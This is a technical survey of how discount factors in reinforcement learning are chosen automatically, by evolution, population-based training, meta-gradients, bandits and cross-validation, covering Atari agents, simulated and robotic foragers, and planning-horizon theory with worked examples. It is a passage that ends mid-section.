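# Discount factors chosen by meta-learning and population-based training in reinforcement learning

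## What a discount factor does, and what it means to select one

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which the program multiplies the value of a reward for each further step of delay. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it comes. Engineers usually pick γ by hand and keep it fixed throughout training, typically at 0.99 or 0.995 (Wang, Pan and colleagues, *AdaGamma*, 2026). Since the 1990s, some researchers have instead used a second, automatic process that tries out discount factors and keeps those under which the program learns best. Whether such a process favours long or short horizons is a question for experiments, but the answer depends on how some terms are defined.

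### The agent and its rewards

The learning program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then produces a number, called the reward, and a new state. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. It learns by changing the policy to get more reward.

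Much of the evidence on selected discount factors comes from games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced the software that connects agents to these games. The agent sees the screen and chooses among the 18 actions the joystick allows. The reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next. An episode lasts from the game's reset until the game ends.

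Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the next reward alone is a poor guide to how good an action was. The quantity that matters is the return, the sum of rewards that follows a moment in time. In its discounted form it is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 1 this is the undiscounted return, which on Atari is simply the points still to come in the game. A value function gives the return to expect from a state if the agent keeps to its policy, and an action-value function does the same for a state together with a first action. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls. A move that scores nothing can have a high value because of where it leads.

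Agents rarely wait for the whole return before they learn from it. They collect rewards for a few steps and then put their own value estimate of the state they have reached in place of the rewards still to come, which is bootstrapping. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting return over n steps as

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv(sₙ)

where v(sₙ) is the agent's estimate of the value of the state n steps on. In this formula γ multiplies two different things: real rewards, and a guess that may be wrong.

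### From γ to seconds

Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 3 points after 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366, so the 3 points count as 1.10 and the agent should wait. With γ = 0.98, the multiplier is only 0.133, so the 3 points count as 0.40 and the agent should take the single point. A change of only 0.01 in γ therefore reverses the decision, with the switch at about γ = 0.989.

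Differences between discount factors are easier to interpret as differences in effective horizon, which is 1/(1−γ) steps. An agent that earns 1 point at every step forever has a discounted return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), the same total it would earn in 1/(1−γ) steps without discounting. The effective horizon is 50 steps for γ = 0.98 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) uses the same conversion for discounts in this range.

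The effective horizon is a rule of thumb rather than a sharp cutoff. A reward one effective horizon away still keeps about 37% of its value, which is why the 3 points were the better choice in the first case above. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) says, more carefully, that the agent neglects rewards *far* beyond the horizon. A reward five horizons away keeps less than 1% of its value.

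On Atari, steps can be converted into playing time. The console runs at 60 frames a second, and agents usually repeat each chosen action for several frames, commonly four or five (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2017). An agent that repeats each action for four frames makes 15 decisions, or steps, a second.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Playing time on Atari | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
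|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.7 seconds | under 0.0001 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 3 seconds | 0.133 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7 seconds | 0.366 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 13 seconds | 0.606 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 67 seconds | 0.905 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 11 minutes | 0.990 |

Halving the distance between γ and 1 doubles the planning horizon, so going from 0.99 to 0.995 extends it by the same factor as going from 0.98 to 0.99. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, report that most Atari agents of the time used 0.99, the highest value that had allowed stable learning on all games, and present their own move to 0.999 as a tenfold increase in planning horizon. The horizon is counted in steps, so the same γ covers different amounts of time at different step lengths. An Atari agent that chose a new action on every frame would look less than two seconds ahead at γ = 0.99. Comparing discount factors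 between two studies therefore requires knowing how long a step lasts in each.

Lengthening an agent's horizon by raising γ can change its choice and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork whose right-hand branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. The discounted return of that branch is 50γ − 50γ², which is 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and falls to zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1. An agent takes the branch only at intermediate values of γ. When γ is very low, the agent gives the 50 too little weight, and when γ is very high, the loss almost cancels the gain.

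### One number with two roles

Wang and colleagues distinguish two functions of γ. It defines the objective, and it damps the bootstrapped estimates that feed into each update.

In the first role, γ is part of the definition of the problem. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching a goal. Without discounting, the agent gets the same return whether it goes straight to the goal or wanders first. Discounting gives it a reason to hurry, because each wasted step lowers the return. A discount factor can also represent the risk that the environment will end. If there is a 1% chance of this before each further step, the reward the agent can expect to collect is exactly the discounted return with γ = 0.99. In both kinds of problem, changing γ changes the goal, so it makes little sense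 to ask which γ works better.

The discount factor's second role is in learning. Suppose the agent bootstraps after one step and its estimate of the next state's value is wrong by 10 points. That error carries into the new estimate as 10γ points, which is 9.9 at γ = 0.99 and 5 at γ = 0.5. A lower γ makes the agent rely less on its own estimates, but also makes it ignore some rewards that matter. When the true aim is an undiscounted or very long-run return, Wang and colleagues regard a γ below 1 as a choice about estimation, not a description of the task.

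Most Atari research falls under the second heading. Machado and colleagues name the episode score, an undiscounted sum, as the primary measure of an agent's performance, but report that agents generally score higher when they train on the discounted sum. They point out that discounting discourages agents from putting off scoring. The thesis on brain-inspired planning adds that deep networks train much more stably with a lower γ, even when the objective has no discounting.

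### Training under one γ and judging by another

An agent can train under one γ while its designers judge it by another, or by a plain score. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) call what the agent optimises the learning metric, which is usually an endless discounted sum of rewards. They call what the designers care about the performance metric, which is usually an undiscounted sum over a limited time. The metric gap is the difference in performance between the best policy under the learning metric and the best policy under the performance metric.

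They calculated this gap in three small tasks, each limited to 12 steps. In the first, the agent must accept a small loss to reach a large later reward, and high discount factors do best. The second has a large reward and a small one. Policies optimal for a high γ take the longer route to the large reward first and run out of time before reaching the small one, while policies optimal for a low γ take the small one first and collect both. In the third, wind sometimes blows the agent off course towards a penalty. An intermediate γ is best there, but no γ closes the gap, because the right move depends on how much time is left and a policy based only on the state cannot take that into account.

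These comparisons use the optimal policy for each γ, so they don't account for how hard each policy is to learn. If an automatic process selects a low γ, that value may have made learning easier, or it may have suited the measure the designers used to score agents. The value alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

For Atari, researchers usually convert the score before comparing games, since a good result is some 30 points in one game and many thousands in another. The human-normalised score sets random play at 0% and a human reference player at 100%:

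human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports a score of 790.4 in *Breakout*, where random play scores 1.7 and the human 30.5. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human is 100%, the agent's score is about 2,739%. In *Skiing*, where scores are negative, random play scores −17,098, the human −4,337 and the agent −4,203, which puts the agent at 101%. One game like *Breakout* can dominate an average, so many studies report the median over all games.

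That median depends strongly on γ. Xu and colleagues tested DeepMind's IMPALA agent, whose published discount factor was 0.99, on 57 games that began from positions in human play. The median was 144.4% with γ = 0.99 and 211.9% with γ = 0.995, which they had found by manual tuning.

### Inner loop and outer loop

Manual tuning of this kind has the same two-loop structure as the automatic methods. The inner loop is the ordinary learning process, which changes the agent's policy under a given discount factor. The outer loop changes the discount factor, and perhaps other settings, based on how well the inner loop did. This requires an outer criterion for judging agents, such as the undiscounted score of a whole game. A researcher who trains one agent at 0.99 and another at 0.995 and keeps the better one is carrying out the outer loop by hand.

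The outer criterion must stay fixed while γ varies, because returns computed under different discount factors are not comparable. An agent that earns 1 point per step has a return of 100 at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.995 for identical play. If each agent were judged by its own discounted return, the higher γ would be selected here without any improvement in behaviour.

Most of the results come from four kinds of automatic outer loop. Artificial evolution gives each agent its own γ as a gene, lets the agents learn, and breeds the next generation from the most successful, with random changes. Population-based training (PBT) trains many agents at once and periodically replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. A meta-gradient method calculates how a slight change in γ would have altered the agent's latest update and, through that update, the outer criterion. It then shifts γ in the direction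 that improves the criterion. A bandit algorithm picks from a fixed set of discount factors, mostly choosing those that have recently led to high scores but still trying the others.

The methods also differ in the criterion they can use. The bandit in Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues' agent learns from the undiscounted score of each episode, which can last up to 30 minutes of play. A meta-gradient needs a differentiable criterion, and Xu and colleagues used the return on a further sample of experience, computed under a fixed reference discount factor γ′. They set γ′ to 0.99 in some runs and 0.995 in others, so the criterion itself had an effective horizon of 7 or 13 seconds of play.

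### Longer or shorter than what

Whether an outer loop lengthened or shortened an agent's horizon depends on which number the γ it chose is compared with. There are at least three candidates, and they can lead to different conclusions.

One baseline for judging a selected discount factor is its starting value. If an outer loop started at IMPALA's published 0.99 and settled at 0.993, the effective horizon would grow from 100 steps to about 143. This comparison is always available, but its result depends as much on where the designers started as on what the outer loop favours. If they had started at 0.999, the same final value would mean that the horizon had shrunk from 1,000 steps to 143.

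Another is the best fixed value, the single γ that scores highest when held constant throughout training. Judged against the hand-tuned 0.995, the same outer loop would have left the horizon too short, at 143 steps when 200 was better. This comparison is more informative but takes more compute, because finding the best value requires training separate agents across a range of values. It also doesn't capture an outer loop's ability to raise or lower γ during training.

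The last measure is the horizon of the outer criterion itself. Thirty minutes of Atari is 27,000 decisions, while γ = 0.9999 gives a horizon of only 10,000 steps and γ = 0.993 gives about 143. Almost every agent trained for a whole-game score therefore has a shorter horizon than the criterion its designers judge it by, so a shortfall alone means little. Its size can be informative, as can whether selection narrows it. A shortfall is also not always a fault. In the 12-step task with two rewards that van Seijen and colleagues built, the agents that collected everything in time were those with low discount factors.

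The permitted range of discount factors limits all three comparisons. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues let their bandit choose from values between 0.99 and 0.9999, and Wang and colleagues, whose method learns a separate γ for each state, restricted it to between 0.900 and 0.999. An outer loop that settles at the edge of its range might have gone further if the range had been wider. If the range starts at 0.99, the loop cannot select a horizon shorter than 100 steps.

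## Evolving the discount factor in simulated animals and robots, from 1994

The earliest of these experiments used genetic algorithms, a form of artificial evolution. Researchers in Japan did much of the work, first with simulated learners and later with small robots that had to find batteries and mates. The experiments showed that artificial evolution can tune a learning rule. They showed much less about the discount factor γ, because some researchers left it out and others concentrated on the settings that evolved alongside it.

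### A genetic algorithm over learning settings

The doctoral thesis of Elfwing (2007), *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability*, sets out the general procedure. Applied to learning settings, it runs as follows:

1. The program creates a population of agents and gives each one a genotype, here a short list of random numbers: say a learning rate of 0.1, a γ of 0.93 and an exploration setting of 0.5.
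2. Each agent starts with no knowledge of the task and learns under its own settings for a fixed lifetime.
3. A fitness function turns the agent's performance into a single number, such as the amount of food it collected.
4. The program draws parents at random, with chances in proportion to fitness. If three agents score 30, 20 and 10, their chances at each draw are 50%, 33% and 17%.
5. Pairs of parents swap part of their lists (crossover), and a few of the numbers change at random (mutation).
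6. The children, which inherit the settings but nothing their parents learned, begin again at step 2.

The fitness function is the outer criterion, and a lifetime of learning is the inner loop. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition*, call this kind of evolution Darwinian because learning restarts in every generation. (In their own later method, as in population-based training, the survivors keep what they have learned.)

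Restarting allows a clean comparison between discount factors, because no agent's score depends on knowledge that an ancestor acquired under a different γ. It also takes a lot of computation, since 100 agents over 50 generations require 5,000 complete training runs. An agent that keeps one γ for life needs a value that suits both its early attempts and its final policy. A gene can avoid this limitation by encoding a constant in a formula, such as the rate at which exploration declines, and Elfwing allows for such genes.

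Whether evolution benefits from each generation learning from scratch depends on the environment. Elfwing cites a 1991 study by Ackley and Littman in which inheriting learned behaviour worked better in a stable world, and a 1997 study by Sasaki and Tokoro in which learning from scratch worked better in a changing one.

Mutating γ from 0.50 to 0.51 barely changes the effective horizon, but the same increase at 0.98 doubles it. A program that mutates γ by similar amounts everywhere therefore searches long horizons more coarsely than short ones.

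### From Q-learning to foraging

Tatsuo Unemi and colleagues applied a genetic algorithm to Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action in each state, in a 1994 paper, *Differentiation of Learning Abilities*. According to the project summary in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research (*1994 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*), evolution arrived at settings close to those people had been choosing from experience, except that the learning rate drifted downwards, contrary to theory. The summary gives no separate figure for the discount factor, γ, but if γ was among the evolved settings, it also ended up close to the values people chose.

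The project also found that when the environment stayed the same and fitness included the learning period, good learners appeared first, but agents born with the best behaviour later replaced them. Unemi's group interpreted this as the Baldwin effect, in which evolution gradually makes innate what earlier generations had to learn. The effect arises because an agent behaves badly until it has learned. Including the learning period in the fitness should therefore favour discount factors that allow quick learning, even if a higher γ would lead to better behaviour in the end. Once the behaviour is innate, γ has little effect on it, so selection on γ weakens.

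Eriksson, Capi and Doya (2003), in *Evolution of meta-parameters in reinforcement learning algorithm*, applied the method to foraging. Their agents were simulated versions of the Cyber Rodent, a two-wheeled, rat-like robot 22 cm long that latches onto battery packs with a magnetic jaw. The number of packs changed during learning. Evolution found settings that also helped real robots learn. According to Elfwing, the study evolved only the learning rate and the temperature, not γ. The temperature controls how often the agent tries actions other than the one it rates highest.

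Eriksson and colleagues found that good values of the settings depended strongly on one another. A simple calculation extends this finding to γ. Suppose one action earns 1 point per step forever and another earns 0.9. Their values differ by 0.1/(1−γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. Under the usual rule, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value divided by the temperature. An agent with a temperature of 1 therefore prefers the better action by about 2.7 to 1 at γ = 0.9 and 22,000 to 1 at γ = 0.99, so raising γ almost eliminates exploration. A temperature that evolved under one γ may work badly under another, which is a reason to evolve the two together.

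### Tuning γ within one life

Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an alternative to evolution in which a single agent adjusts its own learning rate, exploration and γ as it learns. The agent adds a small random disturbance to each setting, acts under the disturbed values, and compares a medium-term running average of its reward with a long-term one. If the medium-term average is higher, the agent shifts each setting in the direction of its disturbance. For example, an agent whose γ happened to move from 0.90 to 0.92 just before its rewards improved would keep part of the increase.

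Schweighofer and Doya tested the algorithm on a non-linear control problem and on a simulated version of a laboratory task with four pictures and two buttons. Each press determined both the immediate gain or loss and the next picture, so the agent had to consider more than the next reward. The algorithm found suitable settings in both fixed and changing environments. They also hypothesized that the brain uses a similar algorithm, and that dopamine neurons could carry the signal that tunes the settings.

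The method has its own settings, including the two averaging times, and Elfwing and colleagues object that choosing them is far from trivial. Schweighofer and Doya had already recognized this difficulty. They count five extra parameters and ask whether tuning them would need a further learning process. The averaging times are a particular problem for γ, because an agent that raises its γ has to relearn its values before it behaves differently, and the benefit may take even longer to appear. Averages over too short a period will miss it. A genetic algorithm avoids this problem by comparing whole lifetimes, but it needs many more of these lifetimes.

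The same paper gives four reasons for not setting γ too close to 1. Agents have limited lifetimes, and a constant risk of death has the same effect as a discount. Some rewards must come in time, as when an animal has to eat before it starves. Long-range predictions are unreliable if the environment is very random or keeps changing. The complexity of learning a value function grows with 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon. The first two reasons concern what is good for the agent, and the last two what it can learn. Together they suggest that an evolved γ should be lower where death is common, food is needed urgently or the future is hard to predict.

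### Evolving rewards along with γ

Elfwing's experiments included γ among the genes. The thesis describes coding it as a real number for evolution to adjust, along with the learning rate, the exploration setting and λ, which controls how far back the agent passes credit for a reward. In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008) evolved such settings together with shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide the agent towards its goal. They used a foraging task and the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. On mountain-car, the best evolved solution improved initial performance more than tenfold and reached a robust policy more than 60 times faster. On the foraging task, a real Cyber Rodent learned about as well with the evolved rewards and settings as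 the simulated one had.

Shaping complicates the interpretation of γ. The experiments used a form in which each state s has a potential Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that extra rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged, but they can greatly reduce how far ahead the agent needs to look. In a corridor with 10 points at the end and γ = 0.9, the true value of a position is 10 points one step from the end, 9 at two steps, 8.1 at three and 7.29 at four. If evolution has set the potentials equal to these values, a step forward from three steps away gives an extra reward of 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, and a step back gives 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.54. An agent that maximizes only the next reward will therefore walk to the end of the corridor.

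Good shaping rewards can thus partly replace a long horizon. The evolved agents showed signs of this. Elfwing reports that λ became small and that the agents soon stopped exploring, always taking the action they rated highest. Credit for a reward fades by a factor of γλ for each step back, so a small λ means that the agents hardly needed to pass rewards back to earlier decisions. The thesis's account of the results gives no final γ. Even if it did, γ would be a risky measure of how far-sighted these agents were, since evolution could build long-run consequences into the rewards instead.

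### Survival and mating as the test

In most genetic algorithms, a designer writes the fitness function. *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2007; published in *Adaptive Behavior* in 2011) does not use one. Cyber Rodent robots were suitable because, as Doya explains, they can capture battery packs and exchange "genes" by infrared. The project had only four robots, so each hosted a group of virtual agents that took turns controlling it. An agent learned to forage and mate during its life, using inherited settings and shaping rewards. It could reproduce only by exchanging genotypes with an agent controlling another robot, and its chance of leaving offspring in its own group depended on its energy level at the time of the exchange.

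Fitness is implicit. A gene spreads if its carriers stay charged and find mates, and no program ranks the agents. In simulation, the method performed about as well as ordinary centralised selection, and better at the start. Elfwing and colleagues then transferred the best solutions to two real robots.

Implicit fitness can still favour different behaviour. In a 2005 forerunner, whose agents evolved but did not learn during their lives, Elfwing compared selection through mating with selection by a central program that scored agents by the batteries they captured. The centrally selected agents captured more batteries, and the others mated more often. The choice of criterion would also matter for an evolving γ. Under central scoring, a longer horizon would have to yield more batteries within a lifetime fixed by the designer. Under implicit fitness, it would have to produce more offspring before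 the agent's turn ends or its energy runs out.

In the later study, exploration quickly evolved to zero. Across 20 simulation runs, agents that mated more often tended to have a smaller λ, which Elfwing attributes to better shaping rewards. These results show that evolved settings adapt to the rewards that evolve with them, but not whether selection lengthened or shortened the agents' horizons.

### A discount for each state

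*Reinforcement learning with state-dependent discount factor* (Yoshida, Uchibe and Doya, 2013) focuses on the discount factor. Its method replaces the single γ with a discount that can differ from state to state, so the weight of a later reward is the product of the discounts along the way. If nine states have a discount of 0.99 and a tenth has 0.5, a reward beyond all ten keeps 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 46%, of its value, compared with 90% if all ten had 0.99. The agent can look far ahead along most routes and still give little weight to anything beyond one particular state.

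A figure in *ncu FY2012 Annual Report 14*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), where Doya's group worked, shows the design of the comparison. One population used Q-learning with a constant discount, and the other used ExQ-learning, a variant with state-dependent discounts. The researchers tracked the average fitness of both populations and mapped the discounts that had evolved for each state after 50 generations.

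A constant γ is a state-dependent discount with the same value in every state, so the best state-dependent discount can never be worse than the best constant one. Finding the best state-dependent discount is harder, because evolution has to adjust more than one number. Varying the discount by state also fits Schweighofer and Doya's first reason for discounting. If γ stands for the chance of surviving another step, it should be lower in dangerous places. Later researchers returned to state-dependent discounts, using gradient methods instead of evolution.

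### Birth and death do the selecting

Recent work at the same institute has taken implicit fitness further, but with γ set by the experimenters instead of evolved. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, simulated about 130 to 150 agents at a time in a flat, walled world with food. Agents gain energy by eating and use it by moving and staying alive. They are more likely to die as their energy falls and as they age. Well-fed agents are more likely to have a child, which takes 40% of the parent's energy and starts with a randomly initialised network, so each child learns from scratch.

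The child inherits two reward values, one for food and one for movement, with mutations. It does not inherit γ, which Kanagawa and Doya fixed at 0.999 for every agent, giving an effective horizon of 1,000 steps. Agents had to eat at least once every 500 to 1,000 steps to maintain their energy, so the horizon extended to about the next meal or two. The runs lasted about ten million steps and produced 300 to 400 generations, or one every 26,000 to 34,000 steps, so the horizon was about 3% to 4% of a generation.

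The reward for food became positive in all five runs. The reward for movement became slightly negative in three, which saves energy, and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns explore before they have found any food. In a smaller world with denser food, the food reward stayed weak, apparently because agents could survive without a strong one. When the food kept moving between the corners of the world, the movement reward was mostly negative in all five runs.

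These rewards evolved for agents with a 1,000-step horizon and might not suit agents with other horizons. A bonus of 0.01 for moving, earned at every step, has a discounted total of 10 points at γ = 0.999 but only 1 point at γ = 0.99, while the reward for eating food within reach is about the same at both values. If γ had also been allowed to evolve, a change in it could have replaced some of the changes in the rewards.

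Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators and let both species evolve. The animals now inherited four rewards, for food, movement, seeing prey and seeing predators. As before, γ did not evolve, and newborns had to learn from scratch. Kanagawa and Doya expected prey to evolve fear, meaning a negative reward for seeing a predator. In the standard setting, a positive reward for seeing other prey evolved first, and fear appeared only in lineages that already had that reward. Prey with this social reward formed groups, and predators ate them less often. Like a shaping reward, the evolved reward reduces the foresight an agent needs, because it arrives as soon as another animal comes into view, well before any attack that the group might prevent.

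Such rewards do not necessarily make an agent live longer. In one version of the experiment, fixed pitfalls replaced the predators. More than 80% of agents died by running into them, yet the evolved reward for seeing a pitfall was positive. Uneaten food had piled up around the edges of the pitfalls, and the agents drawn to it left more offspring.

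## Why learners often do better with a shorter horizon, and schedules that lengthen it

Schweighofer and Doya argued that a γ close to 1 makes learning harder. Later researchers turned this argument into a theorem and measured the effect. An agent evaluated over a long horizon often scores higher if it trains on a shorter one, and the best training horizon grows with the amount of data. Several groups have therefore raised γ by hand during training. An outer loop may likewise pick a short horizon because data is limited, even if the task depends on long-term rewards.

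### Planning with a model that is partly wrong

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analysed an agent that tries every action in every state n times and estimates from the results how likely each next state is. The agent then computes the policy that would be best if those estimates were exactly right. For this computation it may use any γ up to γ_eval, the fixed discount factor that Jiang and colleagues use to score the resulting policy in the real environment.

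A long horizon can hurt an agent that has little data. For example, an agent might have to choose between taking 3 points immediately and pulling a lever that has a 1% chance of opening a room worth 1 point per step forever. The room opened once in five trial pulls, so the agent estimates the chance at 20%. At γ = 0.99, the room is worth 100 points (ignoring the one-step delay) and the lever seems to be worth 20, so the agent pulls it. At γ = 0.9, the room is worth 10 points and the lever seems to be worth 2, so the agent takes the 3 points. That is also the right choice at γ = 0.99, because the lever's true value there is 1 point.

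Jiang and colleagues treat this as overfitting, or fitting the quirks of a small sample. They fixed the rewards and counted the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, only the policy that always takes the largest immediate reward qualifies, barring ties. They proved that the count never falls as γ rises. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is close enough to 1. With more policies to choose from, a poor one is more likely to look best by chance. The theorem doesn't establish whether the count rises gradually or jumps, but *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that it appears to rise gradually, which makes γ a practical way to control it.

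### The bound, with numbers

The loss is the return that the agent gives up compared with the best policy, measured at γ_eval in the state where the gap is widest. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Jiang and colleagues prove that with high probability

loss ≤ (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2ε / (1 − γ)²

The part before the plus sign is the bias, the cost of planning for too short a future even with a perfect model. It equals the effective horizon at γ_eval minus the effective horizon at γ, so it vanishes when the two discount factors are equal. The part after the plus sign is the estimation error, which grows with the square of the effective horizon. Here

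ε = √( ln(2SAP/δ) / 2n )

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of policies that could be optimal at that γ, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Four times as much data halves ε.

For γ_eval = 0.99, the bound works out as follows:

| γ | Effective horizon | Bias | Estimation error, ε = 0.01 | Sum | Estimation error, ε = 0.001 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
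| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 2 | 92 | 0.2 | 90.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 80 | 8 | 88 | 0.8 | 80.8 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 5 | 55 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 20 | 20 |

Of these four values, 0.95 gives the lowest bound when ε = 0.01, and 0.99 gives the lowest when ε = 0.001. For an effective horizon of h steps, the sum is 100 − h + 2εh², which is smallest at h = 1/(4ε). The best horizon is therefore 25 steps for ε = 0.01. For ε = 0.001 it would be 250 steps, which is longer than the evaluation horizon of 100, so the agent should plan at the full 0.99. The best horizon doubles each time the data quadruple, until it reaches 100 steps.

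For simplicity, the table holds ε fixed as γ varies, although ε increases with P, which grows with γ. The effect is modest. With 10 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, increasing the number of candidate policies from one to all 1,024 raises ε by about 43%.

The numbers are nearly useless as predictions. No policy can earn more than 100 points here, so a bound of 200 rules nothing out. In the 10-state example, reducing ε to 0.01 would take more than 30,000 trials of every action in every state. The bias term also assumes the worst case. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a result that Blackwell proved in 1962: every finite problem has some γ below 1 beyond which planning always yields the best long-run average reward. Raising γ past that point gains nothing on that measure, though *On shallow planning under partial observability*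 (2024) points out that a handful of states can make the threshold very high. Only the shape of the bound matters, with high loss at both ends of the range of γ and a best value that moves towards γ_eval as data accumulate.

Jiang and colleagues found this shape in experiments. They generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, set γ_eval to 0.99, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 recorded sequences of 10 steps each. The best γ rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of under three steps. The bound is lowest at γ = 0 even for the largest of these data sets, so it overstates the benefit of a short horizon. The low values are probably due partly to the problems, in which each action leads at random to one of five states and the effects of a choice soon fade.

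The same pattern appeared when the agent had an accurate model but too little computing time to use it fully. UCT plans by simulating many sequences of moves from the current state. On the RockSample benchmark, it always scored best when it looked an intermediate number of steps ahead, and that number grew as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. Prior knowledge can also substitute for data. In *POMRL* (2022), a study of agents that learn across related tasks, the best γ rose when the agent put more weight on accurate prior knowledge.

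### Letting the data choose γ

Jiang and colleagues also chose γ automatically, using cross-validation as a small outer loop. They split the recorded experience into three parts, used two of them to plan with each candidate γ, and scored the resulting policy at γ_eval in a model built from the third. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and kept the γ with the best average score.

Over 10,000 random problems, this procedure came close to the best fixed value at every amount of data. None of the plotted fixed values (0.3, 0.6 and 0.99) did well throughout. Low values did worse when data were plentiful, and high values did worse when data were scarce. The loop therefore lengthened the horizon as evidence accumulated, although no explicit rule required this.

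Jiang and colleagues warn that the method may overrate myopic policies, because a model built from few observations misses rare outcomes and so contains less randomness than the real environment. Other outer loops that judge agents on a small sample could make the same error and select horizons that are too short even for the data available.

### Discounting as regularisation

Regularisation is the general name for techniques that stop a learner from fitting noise, often by penalising extreme estimates. Amit and colleagues showed that a lower γ works this way even for agents that never build a model. In temporal-difference learning, the agent moves its estimate V(s) of a state's value towards r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The size of the move is proportional to r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is equal to

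(γ/γ_eval) × [ (γ_eval/γ)r + γ_evalV(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ)V(s) ]

The bracketed expression is an ordinary update at γ_eval with the reward scaled up, plus an extra term that pulls V(s) towards zero. A penalty of λV(s)², with λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ), would produce exactly this pull. For γ_eval = 0.99, λ is about 0.005 at γ = 0.98, 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.5.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots that had to learn to move from at most 200,000 steps of experience, and scored them on undiscounted return. A γ of around 0.99 did best with the full 200,000 steps, but lower values were generally better with fewer steps, such as 0.8, a horizon of five steps, for a four-legged robot called Ant. The tasks differed widely, so they recommend tuning γ separately for each task and amount of data. In small grid worlds, a conventional penalty on the size of the learned parameters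 helped about as much as lowering γ. The penalised agents kept their long horizon, so this is good evidence that the benefit there came from restraining the estimates.

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* that discounting applies this restraint in the wrong places. They prove that an agent planning at a lower γ chooses the same policy as one that keeps γ_eval but adds imaginary observations to its data. These show the same mix of next states for every action, and each action gets (γ_eval − γ)/γ times as many imaginary observations as it has real ones. At γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9 that factor is 0.1, so an action tried 1,000 times gets 100 imaginary observations and an action tried 10 times gets one. A sensible correction would be strongest for the action with 10 trials, where the data are weakest. Amit and colleagues had noticed the same flaw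 in temporal-difference learning, where rarely visited states receive less regularisation.

Rathnam and colleagues compared lowering γ with adding the same number of imaginary observations to every state and action, using 5,000 data sets in each of three small environments. The equal correction lost less in two environments and about the same in the third. One of the two was River Swim, where an agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward. A formula that set the correction separately for each state and action came close to the best single setting or beat it, with no tuning. Their version for agents without a model worked poorly and did worse than one setting for all states.

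An outer loop that adjusts a single γ therefore has to compromise, regularizing too much in familiar states and too little in unfamiliar ones. Giving each state its own γ would not necessarily fix this, since Rathnam and colleagues note that their state-by-state correction is not equivalent to a state-by-state discount.

### Costs that come from the algorithm

The learning algorithm causes some of the trouble with very low or very high discount factors. Van Seijen and colleagues isolated this effect with a chain of 50 states in which going left is always best, regardless of γ. They updated every state and action in turn, so exploration didn't affect the results. An agent that stored a separate value for each state and action learned the right policy at every γ. Agents that shared features between neighbouring states, as a neural network does, failed below a certain γ, and more sharing raised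 that threshold.

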